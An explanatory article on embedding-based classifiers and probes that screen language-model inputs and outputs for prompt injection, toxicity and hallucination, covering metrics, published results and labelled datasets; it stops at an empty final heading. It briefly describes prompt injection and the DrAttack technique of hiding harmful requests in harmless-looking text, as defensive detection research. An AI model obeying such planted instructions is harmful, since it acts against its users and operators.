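# Embedding-based detectors for toxicity and hallucination in language model outputs

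## How embedding-based detectors work

Language models sometimes produce insults, dangerous instructions or false statements, and an embedding-based detector is one of the cheaper ways for a company to check outputs automatically before users see them. A large pretrained network turns the text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a small classifier turns those numbers into a probability that the text is bad. Someone else has usually trained the large network already for other purposes, so only the classifier needs training, which can take minutes.

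Security researchers use this design against prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in a model's input so that the model obeys them instead of its user or operator. It can also screen a model's outputs for toxic language and hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported by the model's source material.

### From text to vector

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, for every token. These vectors are called hidden states. Texts vary in length, but a simple classifier needs an input of constant size, so developers either average the vectors over all the tokens or take the vector at one position, such as the last token. The resulting vector is the text's embedding.

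A text encoder is a network trained to produce embeddings, usually so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The standard measure of this is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The individual numbers in an embedding mean nothing to a human reader. Reducing a whole text to one vector also loses some of its content, which no classifier can recover from the embedding.

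### The classifier head

The small classifier on top is the classifier head. Logistic regression is the simplest in common use:

p = sigmoid(w·z + b), where sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here z is the embedding, w is a list of weights, one for each number in z, and b is a constant. The dot product w·z multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 becomes 0.5, a sum of 2 becomes 0.88, and a sum of −2 becomes 0.12. For an embedding of 384 numbers, the head has 385 parameters. It draws one flat boundary through the space of embeddings, so if no flat boundary separates good texts from bad ones, more data won't help. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees such as XGBoost can draw bent boundaries. Random forests combine the predictions of many decision trees, while gradient boosting adds trees one after another,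 each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

Training needs texts with labels, y = 1 for bad and y = 0 for good. The developer computes each embedding once and then adjusts w and b to make the binary cross-entropy loss as small as possible. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) gives it for a probe, the usual name for a head trained on a language model's hidden states:

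L = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

A bad text that gets p = 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one that gets p = 0.1 adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes add the most. The pretrained network normally stays frozen during training, so the head learns what counts as bad from the labels, including any errors in them.

To turn a probability into a decision, the operator picks a threshold and flags every text that scores at or above it. The usual default is 0.5, but there is often little reason to keep it. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, built a filter for harmful prompts and used validation data to choose a threshold of 0.25. At that threshold, the filter caught none of 60 prompts made with DrAttack, a technique that hides a harmful request inside harmless-looking text. At 0.03 it caught all 60 and flagged none of 2,000 benign prompts, but Ahmed and colleagues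 found that threshold by trying values on the same 60 prompts. An operator facing a new kind of attack has no such sample.

Other methods choose the threshold using data the operator already has. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, scored a batch of ordinary traffic and set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of it, which requires no examples of attacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of misses and false alarms on validation data, with more weight on false alarms.

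### Scoring a detector

Several metrics describe how well a detector performs at a given threshold. Recall is the share of bad outputs that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of good outputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are bad. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR / (P + R), which is closer to the lower of the two.

AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that the detector scores a random bad output above a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A detector is well calibrated if its scores match how often outputs are actually bad, so about 80% of the outputs that score around 0.8 should be bad. A detector can rank outputs very well and still be badly calibrated.

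Recall and the false positive rate each look at one class only, so in principle they do not depend on how common bad outputs are. Precision depends on it heavily. Take a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate, and run it over 1,000 outputs:

| Share of outputs that are bad | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 90% | 0.90 |
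| 10% | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 50% | 0.64 |
| 1% | 9 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 8% | 0.15 |

The detector and its AUROC are the same in every row. Where 1% of outputs are bad, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.9% to get back to 50% precision at the same recall. Test sets often resemble the top row because researchers like balanced classes. Real traffic tends to look more like the bottom row, which is why Kale and Vishwanath treat a very low false positive rate as a condition for using an injection detector.

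*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) measures this effect in a real detector. Its best probe for unsupported claims has an F1 of 0.763 on a test set where 34.9% of the responses contain such claims. The responses come from six language models. For the two models that make these errors only about 10% of the time, F1 at the same 0.5 threshold drops to about 0.40. The rarity of errors explains only part of the drop, since AUROC is also somewhat lower on those two models (0.81 and 0.82, against an average of 0.86 over all six). An operator who had read only the overall F1 would expect much better performance on them. Calibration is also imperfect, with an average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency of 7 to 9 percentage points on the whole test set and up to 12 on a single type of task.

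### The recipe, as used against prompt injection

Ayub and Majumdar (2024), in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, used about the simplest version of this method. They gathered prompts from six public collections on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. After they removed duplicates, 467,057 prompts remained, of which 23.5% were labeled "malicious". One collection supplied about 97% of the prompts before duplicates were removed, so the data is less varied than "six collections" suggests. They ran every prompt through three text encoders: OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small (1,536 numbers per text), GTE-large (1,024) and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 (384). They then trained logistic regression, XGBoost and a random forest on each set of embeddings, using 80% of the prompts for training and the other 20% for testing.

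The random forest on OpenAI's embeddings had the highest AUROC, 0.764. On the same embeddings, XGBoost reached 0.726 and logistic regression 0.637. The choice of encoder mattered less than the choice of classifier, and the random forest scored 0.731 with GTE-large and 0.730 with MiniLM. When Ayub and Majumdar plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, they saw no clear boundary between benign and malicious prompts, which is consistent with logistic regression's low score.

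They also report a precision of 0.867 and a recall of 0.870 for the best detector, but this recall almost certainly doesn't mean that it caught 87% of attacks. The published numbers are consistent with each other if precision and recall are averages over both classes, weighted by class size, and if the AUROC was computed from yes-or-no predictions instead of probabilities. In that case, AUROC is the mean of recall on malicious prompts and the share of benign prompts that pass. Under these assumptions, the detector catches about 56% of malicious prompts, with a false positive rate of about 4%. These rates give a weighted average precision of 0.866, almost exactly the published figure. If this reading is right, the detector's true ranking ability is probably better than its AUROC of 0.764, but at the default threshold it catches a much smaller share of attacks than 87%.

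The comparison with four ready-made injection classifiers is even less clear. Three of them have AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.53, recall above 0.9 and precision of about 0.76. Injections make up 23.5% of the data, so a classifier with no skill should have a precision of about 0.235 in detecting them. Benign prompts make up the other 76.5%, so the reported precision and recall seem to measure how well the classifiers recognise benign prompts. The embedding-based detector has a higher AUROC, but the classifiers it was compared with were close to guessing on this dataset.

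In a single sentence near the end, the paper proposes indirect prompt injection, toxicity and hallucination as further targets for a similar approach, but it includes no experiments on any of them.

*Embedding-Based Detection of Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks in Large Language Models* (2026), from the University of the West of England, covers indirect injection, where the attack sits in a web page, email or document that the model reads. The study used the same three encoders, joined the user's request to the outside content before embedding it, and trained tree-based heads on 70,000 examples. The best pairing, OpenAI's encoder with XGBoost, reached an F1 of 0.977 and an AUROC of 0.997. That AUROC is far above the earlier 0.764, but the data may account for much of the difference. All 35,000 attacks came from a public benchmark, while GPT-4o-mini wrote all 35,000 benign examples. A head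 could therefore do very well by recognising GPT-4o-mini's style, without learning anything about attacks. That style would be a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in this dataset but isn't what the detector is supposed to detect.

Hidden-state probes can score well by learning shortcuts specific to their training datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained injection and jailbreak probes on a mix of 18 datasets. A probe on the open model Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and tested on it, the AUROC was 0.912, and on the smallest of the four models it was 0.829.

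Kale and Vishwanath tried to pass the standard test without looking at the model. They reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 using only seven numbers that describe the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. To fix this, they used better negatives: the same moment in the same conversation without the injection, and harmless text in the attack's formatting. Across six models, with the classifier unchanged, the median false alarm rate fell from 59% to 17% on the injection-free conversations and from 95% to 11% on the harmless look-alikes. These figures cover only applications that also appeared in training. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but how many attacks the probes caught depended on the model. The method therefore does detect injections, but its scores on its own test data are a poor guide to how many.

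### Where the vector comes from

A text encoder needs the least access to the generator. It reads only the finished text, so it works even when the generator is a closed model behind a commercial interface. It also takes little compute. The encoder in *Reflex-Guard* has 33 million parameters and takes 35 milliseconds per prompt on a modest GPU. Adding a logistic regression classifier brings the total to 38 milliseconds, compared with the 255 that Ahmed and colleagues give for Llama Guard 2, a full language model that Meta fine-tuned to classify unsafe text. With this classifier, the filter caught 94.7% of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 5.4%. In a test of the whole pipeline, the average time rose to 53 milliseconds, and the slowest 1% of prompts took over 300.

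Computing the embedding takes nearly all of a detector's running time. The 0.001 milliseconds per sample reported in *Embedding-Based Detection of Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks in Large Language Models* covers only the classifier head, so it is a poor guide to the delay a user would notice. Providers of hosted encoders, such as OpenAI, also charge a small fee per call and receive the text being checked. Running an encoder on the operator's own machines avoids the fee and keeps the text in-house, though the two open encoders in that study were less accurate.

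An observer is a separate language model that reads the output, and a probe classifies the observer's hidden states. Rathmayr and colleagues gave their observer the source passages, the question and the response, and ran the text through once without generating anything. They averaged the hidden states at a middle layer over the response's tokens, rescaled and compressed the average, and fed it to logistic regression. On an A100, a data-centre processor, this took 60 milliseconds with a 3-billion-parameter observer and 198 milliseconds with a 14-billion-parameter one. The operator needs an observer with downloadable weights and hardware to run it on, but not access to the generator. The probe is specific to the observer, layer and numeric precision it was trained with. When the precision accidentally differed between training and use, AUROC dropped by 0.02 to 0.16.

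Using the generator's hidden states takes almost no extra computation, because the generator computes them anyway. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of Gemini, Google's main language model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probe matched or beat language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, whereas having a second, comparably capable model check every exchange could double the cost of running the system. However, building such a probe requires access to the generator's internals, and according to Rathmayr and colleagues, changing the generator invalidates the probe. For operators who rent a closed model, Fomin suggests running a smaller open model alongside it, which amounts to using an observer.

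An LLM judge, a language model prompted to say in words whether a text is bad, is among the slowest detectors. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026), which compares injection detectors, reports that a small fine-tuned text classifier takes about 6 milliseconds, a hidden-state probe about 60, and a judge on the scale of seconds. Operators can also combine detectors. Kramár and colleagues let a probe decide the clear cases and sent the rest, about 8%, to a language model. The pair made fewer errors than either did alone, though the error bars are wide.

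### Doing without a classifier head

Some methods keep the embedding and drop the head. Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, compare a suspect prompt x′ with a clean version x of the same prompt, using one minus their cosine similarity:

Drift(x, x′) = 1 − f(x)·f(x′) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(x′)‖)

Here f is the encoder. The method flags the prompt if the drift exceeds a threshold. Cosine similarity weighs every direction in the embedding space equally, whereas a trained head such as logistic regression learns which directions go with the label. A shift in topic and a planted instruction can therefore produce the same drift. However, using a threshold without a trained head requires no labelled examples in principle, only something to compare with.

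In practice the saving is smaller. Sekar and colleagues fine-tuned their encoders on labelled pairs before applying the "zero-shot" method. They set the threshold by fitting two overlapping bell curves to the drift scores, with a 3% cap on false positives and a target of flagging about half of all pairs. Half of their 51,603 test pairs did contain injections, so the target relied on a proportion that an operator wouldn't know. Accuracy ranged from 91% to 96% across four encoders, one of which had a false positive rate of 5.5% despite the cap.

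The main obstacle to using this method on model outputs is that it needs a clean counterpart, and users don't have a correct version of the answer when they ask the model. A source document can stand in for the correct version, but an answer can closely match its source in topic and wording and still contain a wrong number.

### From attacks in the input to faults in the output

Four kinds of fault matter in model outputs. Toxicity is language that annotators judge to be rude, hateful or threatening. Harmful content is output that breaks a safety policy. It need not be toxic, as with polite instructions for making a nerve agent. A faithfulness error is a hallucination that the supplied source text does not support. Faithfulness errors matter most in retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers from documents fetched for the question. A factual error is a hallucination that is false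 about the world, whether or not the model was given a source.

*Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), gives examples of both kinds of hallucination, faithfulness errors and factual errors. A model makes a faithfulness error when it is given a text on how plastic pollution harms marine life and answers that the pollution disrupts recycling in cities. It makes a factual error when it names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia. An answer can contain one kind of error without the other. For example, a model asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* might name the right author and add that she completed the manuscript in 1797. If the source never mentions 1797, the addition is unfaithful even if it is true. A model that faithfully repeats a mistaken document makes a factual error but not a faithfulness error.

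These differences determine what the vector has to contain. An injection is text that gives instructions where none belong, so the evidence is in the input. Similarly, most of the evidence for toxicity is in the wording of the output. Harmful content often depends on the request as well, since "yes, twice the dose" means nothing without it. A faithfulness error is a mismatch between two texts, so an embedding of the answer alone cannot show it. Rathmayr and colleagues therefore had their observer read the source and the question first, even though they averaged only over the response.

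Factual errors are even harder to detect. Without a source, the detector can't check whether Jeddah is the capital and has to rely on what the encoder or language model learned in training. Alansari and Luqman list embedding-based detection as one of five families of hallucination detector, alongside retrieval of outside evidence and measures of the model's uncertainty. They rate it as good at catching differences in meaning but weaker on unfamiliar subjects and in languages with little training data.

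Input and output checks also differ in timing. An input check can finish before the generator starts, while an output check has to wait for the answer or work on an unfinished one. Kramár and colleagues, whose findings went into probes now running on Gemini, studied only inputs and left outputs to future work. Outputs are also harder to label, because an injection in a dataset was usually written as an attack and labeled as one, while a language model's false sentences look like its true ones until someone checks them.

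## The labelled data these detectors need

There are four common ways to label a classifier head's training data. People can read and judge the texts. A language model can write false answers on request, so the labels are known in advance. A program can compare each answer with a reference answer. Finally, another classifier or language model can act as the judge. Each method passes its own kind of error on to the detector. Several well-known datasets combine two or more of these methods.

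### Toxic and harmful text

Civil Comments, one of the largest toxicity datasets, consists of reader comments from English-language news sites and contains no language model output. It has about 1.8 to 2 million comments, depending on the count. The comment-hosting company of the same name made them public when it closed in 2017. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), about ten annotators rated the toxicity of each comment, though some comments had more than 100 annotators. Each comment's label is the share of annotators who found it toxic. About 8% of the comments count as toxic. Developers who need yes-or-no labels can take the majority view, but then a comment that six of ten annotators found toxic gets the same label as one that all ten did.

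*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead collected answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open language model, to questions that other researchers had written to draw out harmful answers. More than 70 crowdworkers labelled the pairs, judging each question and answer together against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to animal abuse. A pair counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any category, so a harmful request with a good refusal is safe. The dataset has 333,963 labelled rows but only 99,734 different pairs, built on 16,851 prompts, because each pair has 3.34 annotations on average. A developer who splits the rows at random will therefore put the same text in both the training set and the test set. About 55% of the labels are "unsafe", far more than in ordinary traffic.

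*Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) is smaller, and its labels come from both people and language models. The Nvidia dataset has 34,248 samples, of which 16,880 are prompts alone and 17,368 are prompts with a response. The researchers used Mistral-7B for most of the responses because it often complied with harmful requests, and added 5,200 refusals from Gemma-2-27B for balance. Twelve annotators labelled whole conversations, with at least three judging each one. A conversation labelled unsafe can still contain a safe response, because the model may have refused a harmful request. The researchers therefore had a "jury" of three language models judge the responses in these conversations and took the majority verdict.

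Every "unsafe" label on a response in Aegis 2.0 therefore depends on the jury. Ghosh and colleagues chose the jury's members and prompts by how well their verdicts matched those of WildGuard, a safety classifier whose training data came mostly from GPT-4. Using the jury's labels instead of the conversation-level ones made their classifier much better at judging responses. But one of their test sets came from the WildGuard project, so part of the gain may come from similarities between the jury's labelling and WildGuard's.

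Detectors built on this data reproduce those patterns. *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson, 2026) uses both Aegis 2.0 and BeaverTails for a detector that tracks how embeddings change from token to token. The detector was tested on 12,000 Aegis samples, but the official test split has only 1,984, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of classifiers tested on that split.

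### Why hallucination labels cost more

An annotator can usually judge an insult by reading it. Finding a faithfulness error also requires reading the source and checking every claim against it. Finding a factual error requires knowing the subject or looking up the facts.

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the main human-labelled dataset of faithfulness errors. It contains 17,790 responses, one from each of six language models to each of 2,965 inputs. The models answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages, summarised news articles, or described a restaurant or nightlife business from structured data and customer reviews. The source was on average about three times as long as the response. The annotators had degrees in English, communications or similar subjects and were paid $25 an hour. Two of them independently marked the exact spans of each response that the source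 contradicted or didn't support, and a third review followed if they differed considerably. The annotators found 14,289 such spans, in 43.1% of the responses. These errors appeared in 68.6% of business descriptions and 29.1% of answers to questions.

The annotators followed strict conventions. If a response said that a restaurant takes credit cards and the source didn't, they marked this as a hallucination even if it was probably true. They did the same when a model read an empty data field as "no". Niu and colleagues gave these spans separate tags so that users can treat them differently. A developer who ignores the tags gets a detector that flags unsupported statements, including some true ones. As Rathmayr and colleagues point out, RAGTruth's training and test data were labelled under the same convention, so we can't tell from a good test score whether a detector tracks support in general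 or only this convention.

Crowdworkers cost less, but they need more supervision. For *DelucionQA*, Sadat, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT passages from a Jeep's manual and collected 2,038 answers to questions about the car. Three crowdworkers, paid $10 an hour, checked each answer sentence by sentence. The workers needed a strong record on the platform and had to pass a short test first. The 738 answers with at least one unsupported sentence were labelled as hallucinated.

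Labelling answers on specialist subjects can require experts or at least some calculation. HaluBench, a dataset of faithfulness errors, includes a question about PepsiCo's fixed asset turnover ratio in 2018. Few crowdworkers could quickly check the answer, which requires finding the revenue and two years of property values in the accounts and dividing the revenue by the average property value.

Labelling costs more when errors are rare. At an error rate of 10%, a developer has to label about 10,000 answers to find 1,000 hallucinations. Researchers often reduce this work by collecting answers that are more likely to be wrong. For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT answer each of a large set of user queries three times and kept the 5,000 queries where the three answers differed most. Human labellers, who could use search engines, found hallucinations in 977 of the responses,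 or 19.5%. This rate is a poor guide to how often ChatGPT hallucinated in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues had selected queries likely to produce hallucinations.

WikiBio GPT-3, a widely used dataset of factual errors, is much smaller. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, then labelled 39.9% of the 1,908 sentences as majorly inaccurate, 33.1% as having minor errors and 27.0% as accurate. When two annotators disagreed, they kept the more severe label, which slightly raises the share of sentences labelled as hallucinated. Sentences from the same passage share a subject, so the dataset is much less varied than 1,908 sentences on separate subjects would be.

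### False answers made to order

The larger part of HaluEval uses no human labelling. Li and colleagues took 30,000 examples from existing datasets of questions, dialogues and news summaries, and had ChatGPT write a false counterpart to each correct output. ChatGPT did this under two styles of instruction, then picked the more plausible version. For question answering, the prompt limited false answers to about five words more than the correct one, so a false answer can still be much longer than a one-word correct answer such as "Conservative".

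This method produces many cheap labels, and the false answer usually closely resembles the true one. But a model told to write something false may make different mistakes from a model trying to answer correctly. Niu and colleagues give this as a reason for collecting natural responses, and Manakul and colleagues raise the same concern about datasets made by altering true texts. The correct and false answers also have different authors, so a detector can learn to separate them by writing style instead of accuracy. And if ChatGPT accidentally writes something true, the answer is still labelled "hallucinated".

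HaluBench combines natural errors with deliberately created ones, and later papers can describe it misleadingly. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) assembled it in *Lynx* from roughly 15,000 examples, each with a source text, a question, an answer and a label. About two thirds of the examples (10,000) come from HaluEval's question-answering part. Another 900 come from RAGTruth, and 160 of these contain hallucinations. Ravi and colleagues call these 900 RAGTruth's test split, but that split has 2,700 responses, and the figures match its question-answering third. The other 4,000 examples come equally from FinanceBench (financial documents), DROP (reading comprehension), and CovidQA and PubMedQA (medical research).

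These four datasets had only correct answers, so Ravi and colleagues had GPT-4o subtly alter half of them. One DROP example describes a football game in which a Chiefs kicker made a 42-yard field goal and a Rams kicker made a 41-yard one. The question is which team kicked the longest field goal, and the hallucinated answer is "Rams". That word appears throughout the source, so the answer's wording and topic don't show that it is wrong.

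Human annotators checked 50 examples from each of the four datasets, and their judgements agreed with the labels about 94% of the time. The researchers also labelled the whole FinanceBench part by hand. The labels for most of the benchmark therefore depend on an instruction to ChatGPT or GPT-4o. *Token-Guard* (2026), which uses HaluBench in its experiments, describes the parts by the sizes of the original datasets, including 10,000 pairs for FinanceBench and 2,000 for CovidQA, but HaluBench contains 1,000 examples from each.

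### Disagreement between annotators

Raw agreement is hard to compare across datasets because annotators agree fairly often by chance, especially when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ the rate expected by chance. In BeaverTails, about 55% of labels are "unsafe", so two people labelling at random in these proportions would agree about 51% of the time. The reported agreement of 81.7% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.63. For RAGTruth's labels of whether a response contains any hallucination, the same calculation gives about 0.83.

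| Dataset | What annotators judged | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | Safety of a conversation | about 74% | not reported |
| BeaverTails | Safety of a question and answer | 81.7% | about 0.63 (estimated) |
| RAGTruth | Any hallucination in a response | 91.8% | about 0.83 (estimated) |
| HaluEval, human-labelled part | Any hallucination in a response | not reported | 0.81 |
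| WikiBio GPT-3 | Whether a sentence is accurate | not reported | 0.75 |
| DelucionQA | Support for a sentence | not reported | 0.55 |

People seem to agree more about whether a response contains a hallucination than about whether it is harmful, provided they have something to check the response against. The last column mixes slightly different statistics, though, and the two estimates assume that annotators use each label about as often as it appears in the final data. The WikiBio figure comes from only the 201 sentences that had two annotators, and it drops to 0.60 when annotators also have to separate major from minor errors. Agreement on RAGTruth also falls, to 78.8%, when annotators have to mark the same spans.

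DelucionQA is the exception, with the lowest figure in the table. Annotators found that the manual supported 77% of its sentences, which makes chance agreement very likely and lowers the corrected score. Sadat and colleagues therefore compared the majority labels with an expert's on 30 examples. F1 was 0.97 for supported sentences and 0.92 for sentences that the manual neither supported nor contradicted. The sample had no contradicted sentences, so the check did not test the labels for those.

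### Who decides what is toxic

More annotators can average out careless mistakes, but they can't remove a bias that most of them share. Bias can also come from the choice of texts, even if every label is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon et al., 2018) found that a classifier trained on Wikipedia discussion comments gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Words for some groups appeared disproportionately often in toxic comments, so the classifier treated the words themselves as evidence of toxicity. Adding harmless texts that contained these words reduced the bias.

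Sap and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that annotators were more likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Classifiers trained on such labels flagged these tweets up to twice as often as others. Annotators who were told which dialect a tweet was probably in were less likely to call it offensive. A classifier head trained on the original labels would learn to treat dialect as a sign of toxicity, and the resulting errors would count as correct on a test set labelled by the same annotators.

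*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) later moved from artificial test sentences to real comments. It introduced labels for 450,000 of the Civil Comments texts that record which identity groups each comment mentions. The share of toxic comments differs between groups, so a detector can again gain accuracy by reacting to the mention of a group. With these labels, a developer can measure a detector's false positive rate on comments about each group. The researchers used models to select some comments that were likely to mention a group, so the labelled comments are not a random sample.

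*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) tested whether annotators' identity affects their toxicity ratings. The study used 25,500 Civil Comments texts, with 8,500 each that mentioned African Americans, LGBTQ people or neither. Annotators who belonged to one of these groups rated comments about their own group differently from other annotators, and the difference was statistically significant. A company therefore has to decide whose judgement its detector should reproduce. If it takes a majority vote among whichever annotators are available, it makes that choice by default.

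### Labels from matching and from other models

Automatic answer matching is the cheapest way to label answers to questions that have known answers. A program marks an answer correct if it contains the reference answer or shares enough words with it. The program may reject a correct paraphrase, and it will accept an answer that names the right author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds an invented date. A detector trained on such labels learns mainly to judge whether short answers are correct, and learns much less about unsupported details in long ones.

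A language model can label outputs more flexibly, but a detector trained on those labels also learns the model's mistakes. People can check the labels to catch these. *LUMINA* (2025) describes HalluRAG, a dataset in which GPT-4o wrote questions from Wikipedia sentences, three smaller models answered them, GPT-4o labelled the answers, and humans verified the labels. Checking a label that comes with reasons should be faster than labelling from scratch, although people may accept a plausible mistake.

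Toxicity researchers often use classifiers both to label the data and to measure the result. In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in a model's hidden states that lead to toxic text. They started with 2,000 prompts from a collection scored by Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. They then scored the model's continuations with a second classifier and counted a token as toxic if removing it lowered the score enough. They used a third, Detoxify, to measure how much toxicity remained after the intervention. If all three classifiers mistake the same dialect or group names for signs of toxicity, the results will look good and nobody will notice the error.

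Such errors don't simply cancel out in a large sample. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) shows that a classifier's mistakes can bias the conclusions when researchers use its output as data in a statistical analysis. In an example with toxicity in 448,000 Civil Comments texts, a correction based on a random sample of 10,000 human annotations worked. For detectors, too, a modest random sample of human labels is a useful check on a much larger set of automatic ones.

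In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) tried to train hallucination probes without human labels for the model's answers. They used weak supervision, which replaces careful labels with imperfect ones that are easier to obtain. Llama-2-7B answered questions about Wikipedia passages, including some questions that couldn't be answered from the passages. One labelling method checked whether the response contained the reference answer. If it didn't, the method compared the embeddings of the two and accepted the response if their cosine similarity was at least 0.72. For unanswerable questions, it looked for phrases such as "cannot determine". In a second method, Mistral-7B judged whether the passage supported the answer, and the probes were trained on these verdicts alone.

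On 5,000 held-out answers, the five probes had AUROCs of 0.744 to 0.858. Mistral-7B had labelled the test answers too, so these scores measure how well a probe predicts Mistral's labels, including the wrong ones. When Salehmohamed and colleagues used similarity to the reference answers alone as a detector, its AUROC was 0.41, which is worse than guessing, and reversing the scores would raise it only to 0.59. The similarity scores and Mistral's labels evidently differ a lot, and without human labels there is no way to tell which are closer to the truth. The probes may well detect real hallucinations, but this experiment doesn't measure how many.

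### How many labels are enough

There is little published evidence on how many labelled examples a detector needs, and the number depends on how many parameters its head has. The largest observer that Rathmayr and colleagues tested gives 5,120 numbers per response, so a plain logistic regression has 5,121 parameters to fit with RAGTruth's 15,090 training labels. At the default settings, it largely memorised the training examples, reaching an AUROC of 0.9995 on them but only 0.801 on the test data.

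The same labels were enough once the researchers constrained the head. They compressed each vector to 512 numbers before fitting, and the test AUROC rose to 0.894. Keeping all the numbers and penalising large weights more heavily worked slightly better across the four observers. A developer with disappointing results should therefore try a more constrained head before paying for more labels. The source of the labels also matters. Rathmayr and colleagues found that these 15,090 labels worked better than far larger sets made for a different task.

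An experiment by Ravi and colleagues is the closest thing to a learning curve, although they fine-tuned a whole 70-billion-parameter language model, Llama 3, instead of training a small head. With 2,400 training examples from four datasets, the model's accuracy on the RAGTruth part of HaluBench was 80.2%, lower than the original model's 83.8% and the 82.2% that calling every answer faithful would have scored. Only 600 of the training examples came from RAGTruth, and GPT-4o had altered half of those to create errors, so they may have taught the model little about natural errors. After the researchers added about 2,000 more RAGTruth examples, accuracy there rose to 85.8%, but it fell by one to two points on DROP and PubMedQA, and overall accuracy rose only from 87.4% to 87.8%.

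Testing also requires labels, and the number of examples in the rarer class limits how reliable the results are. RAGTruth's test split has 450 responses from GPT-4, but only 42 of them contain hallucinations. When Rathmayr and colleagues combined their probe with a second detector, the combination had an AUROC of 0.872 on the 450 responses, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 0.93. An interval that wide could include both mediocre and very good detectors. Estimating a false positive rate requires many good outputs instead. If the true rate is 1%, a test on 1,000 good outputs will typically give an estimate between about 0.4% and 1.6%. When errors are rare, as they are in real traffic, that range makes a large difference to precision.

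## What theory says an embedding can reveal

A classifier head can use only the information in the embedding, however good its labels are. Two theoretical arguments suggest when that information won't be enough. First, the way developers train text encoders tends to give similar vectors to true and false statements on the same subject. Second, as a matter of logic, a detector can't reliably determine a label that depends on a text it never receives.

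### How encoders learn similarity

Developers train many text encoders with a contrastive objective. They collect positive pairs, meaning texts that should get similar vectors, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Other texts serve as negatives. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, analysed a widely used form of the loss. For one positive pair (x, y), it is:

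L = −log [ e^(f(x)·f(y)/τ) / ( e^(f(x)·f(y)/τ) + Σᵢ e^(f(xᵢ)·f(y)/τ) ) ]

Here f is the encoder, which scales every vector to length 1, so each dot product is a cosine similarity. The xᵢ are the negatives, and τ, the temperature, is a small positive constant. The loss is close to zero when y is much more similar to x than to any negative. Wang and Isola proved that, as the number of negatives grows, the loss comes to reward giving both texts in a positive pair the same vector and spreading the vectors evenly over the sphere. Neither property concerns whether the texts are true, and the developer's choice of pairs determines what counts as similar.

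Suppose the question "What is the capital of Australia?" has a similarity of 0.8 to the passage "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and 0.1 to a random passage about photosynthesis. With τ = 0.05, the first exponential is about 1.2 million times the second, so even a thousand such negatives would leave a loss below 0.001. Further training on this pair with such negatives would barely change the encoder, even if it had not learned to distinguish Canberra from Sydney. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is on the same topic and differs from the correct passage by only one word, so its similarity to the question will probably be close to 0.8 too.

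A developer can add the Sydney sentence as a negative. If its similarity to the question is 0.78, the loss jumps to 0.51 and training pushes the two apart. The survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) describes how such "hard" negatives force an encoder to learn finer distinctions. But this only moves the Sydney sentence away from one question. The loss doesn't move it towards other false sentences, which a general detector of falsehoods would need.

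### What small distances hide

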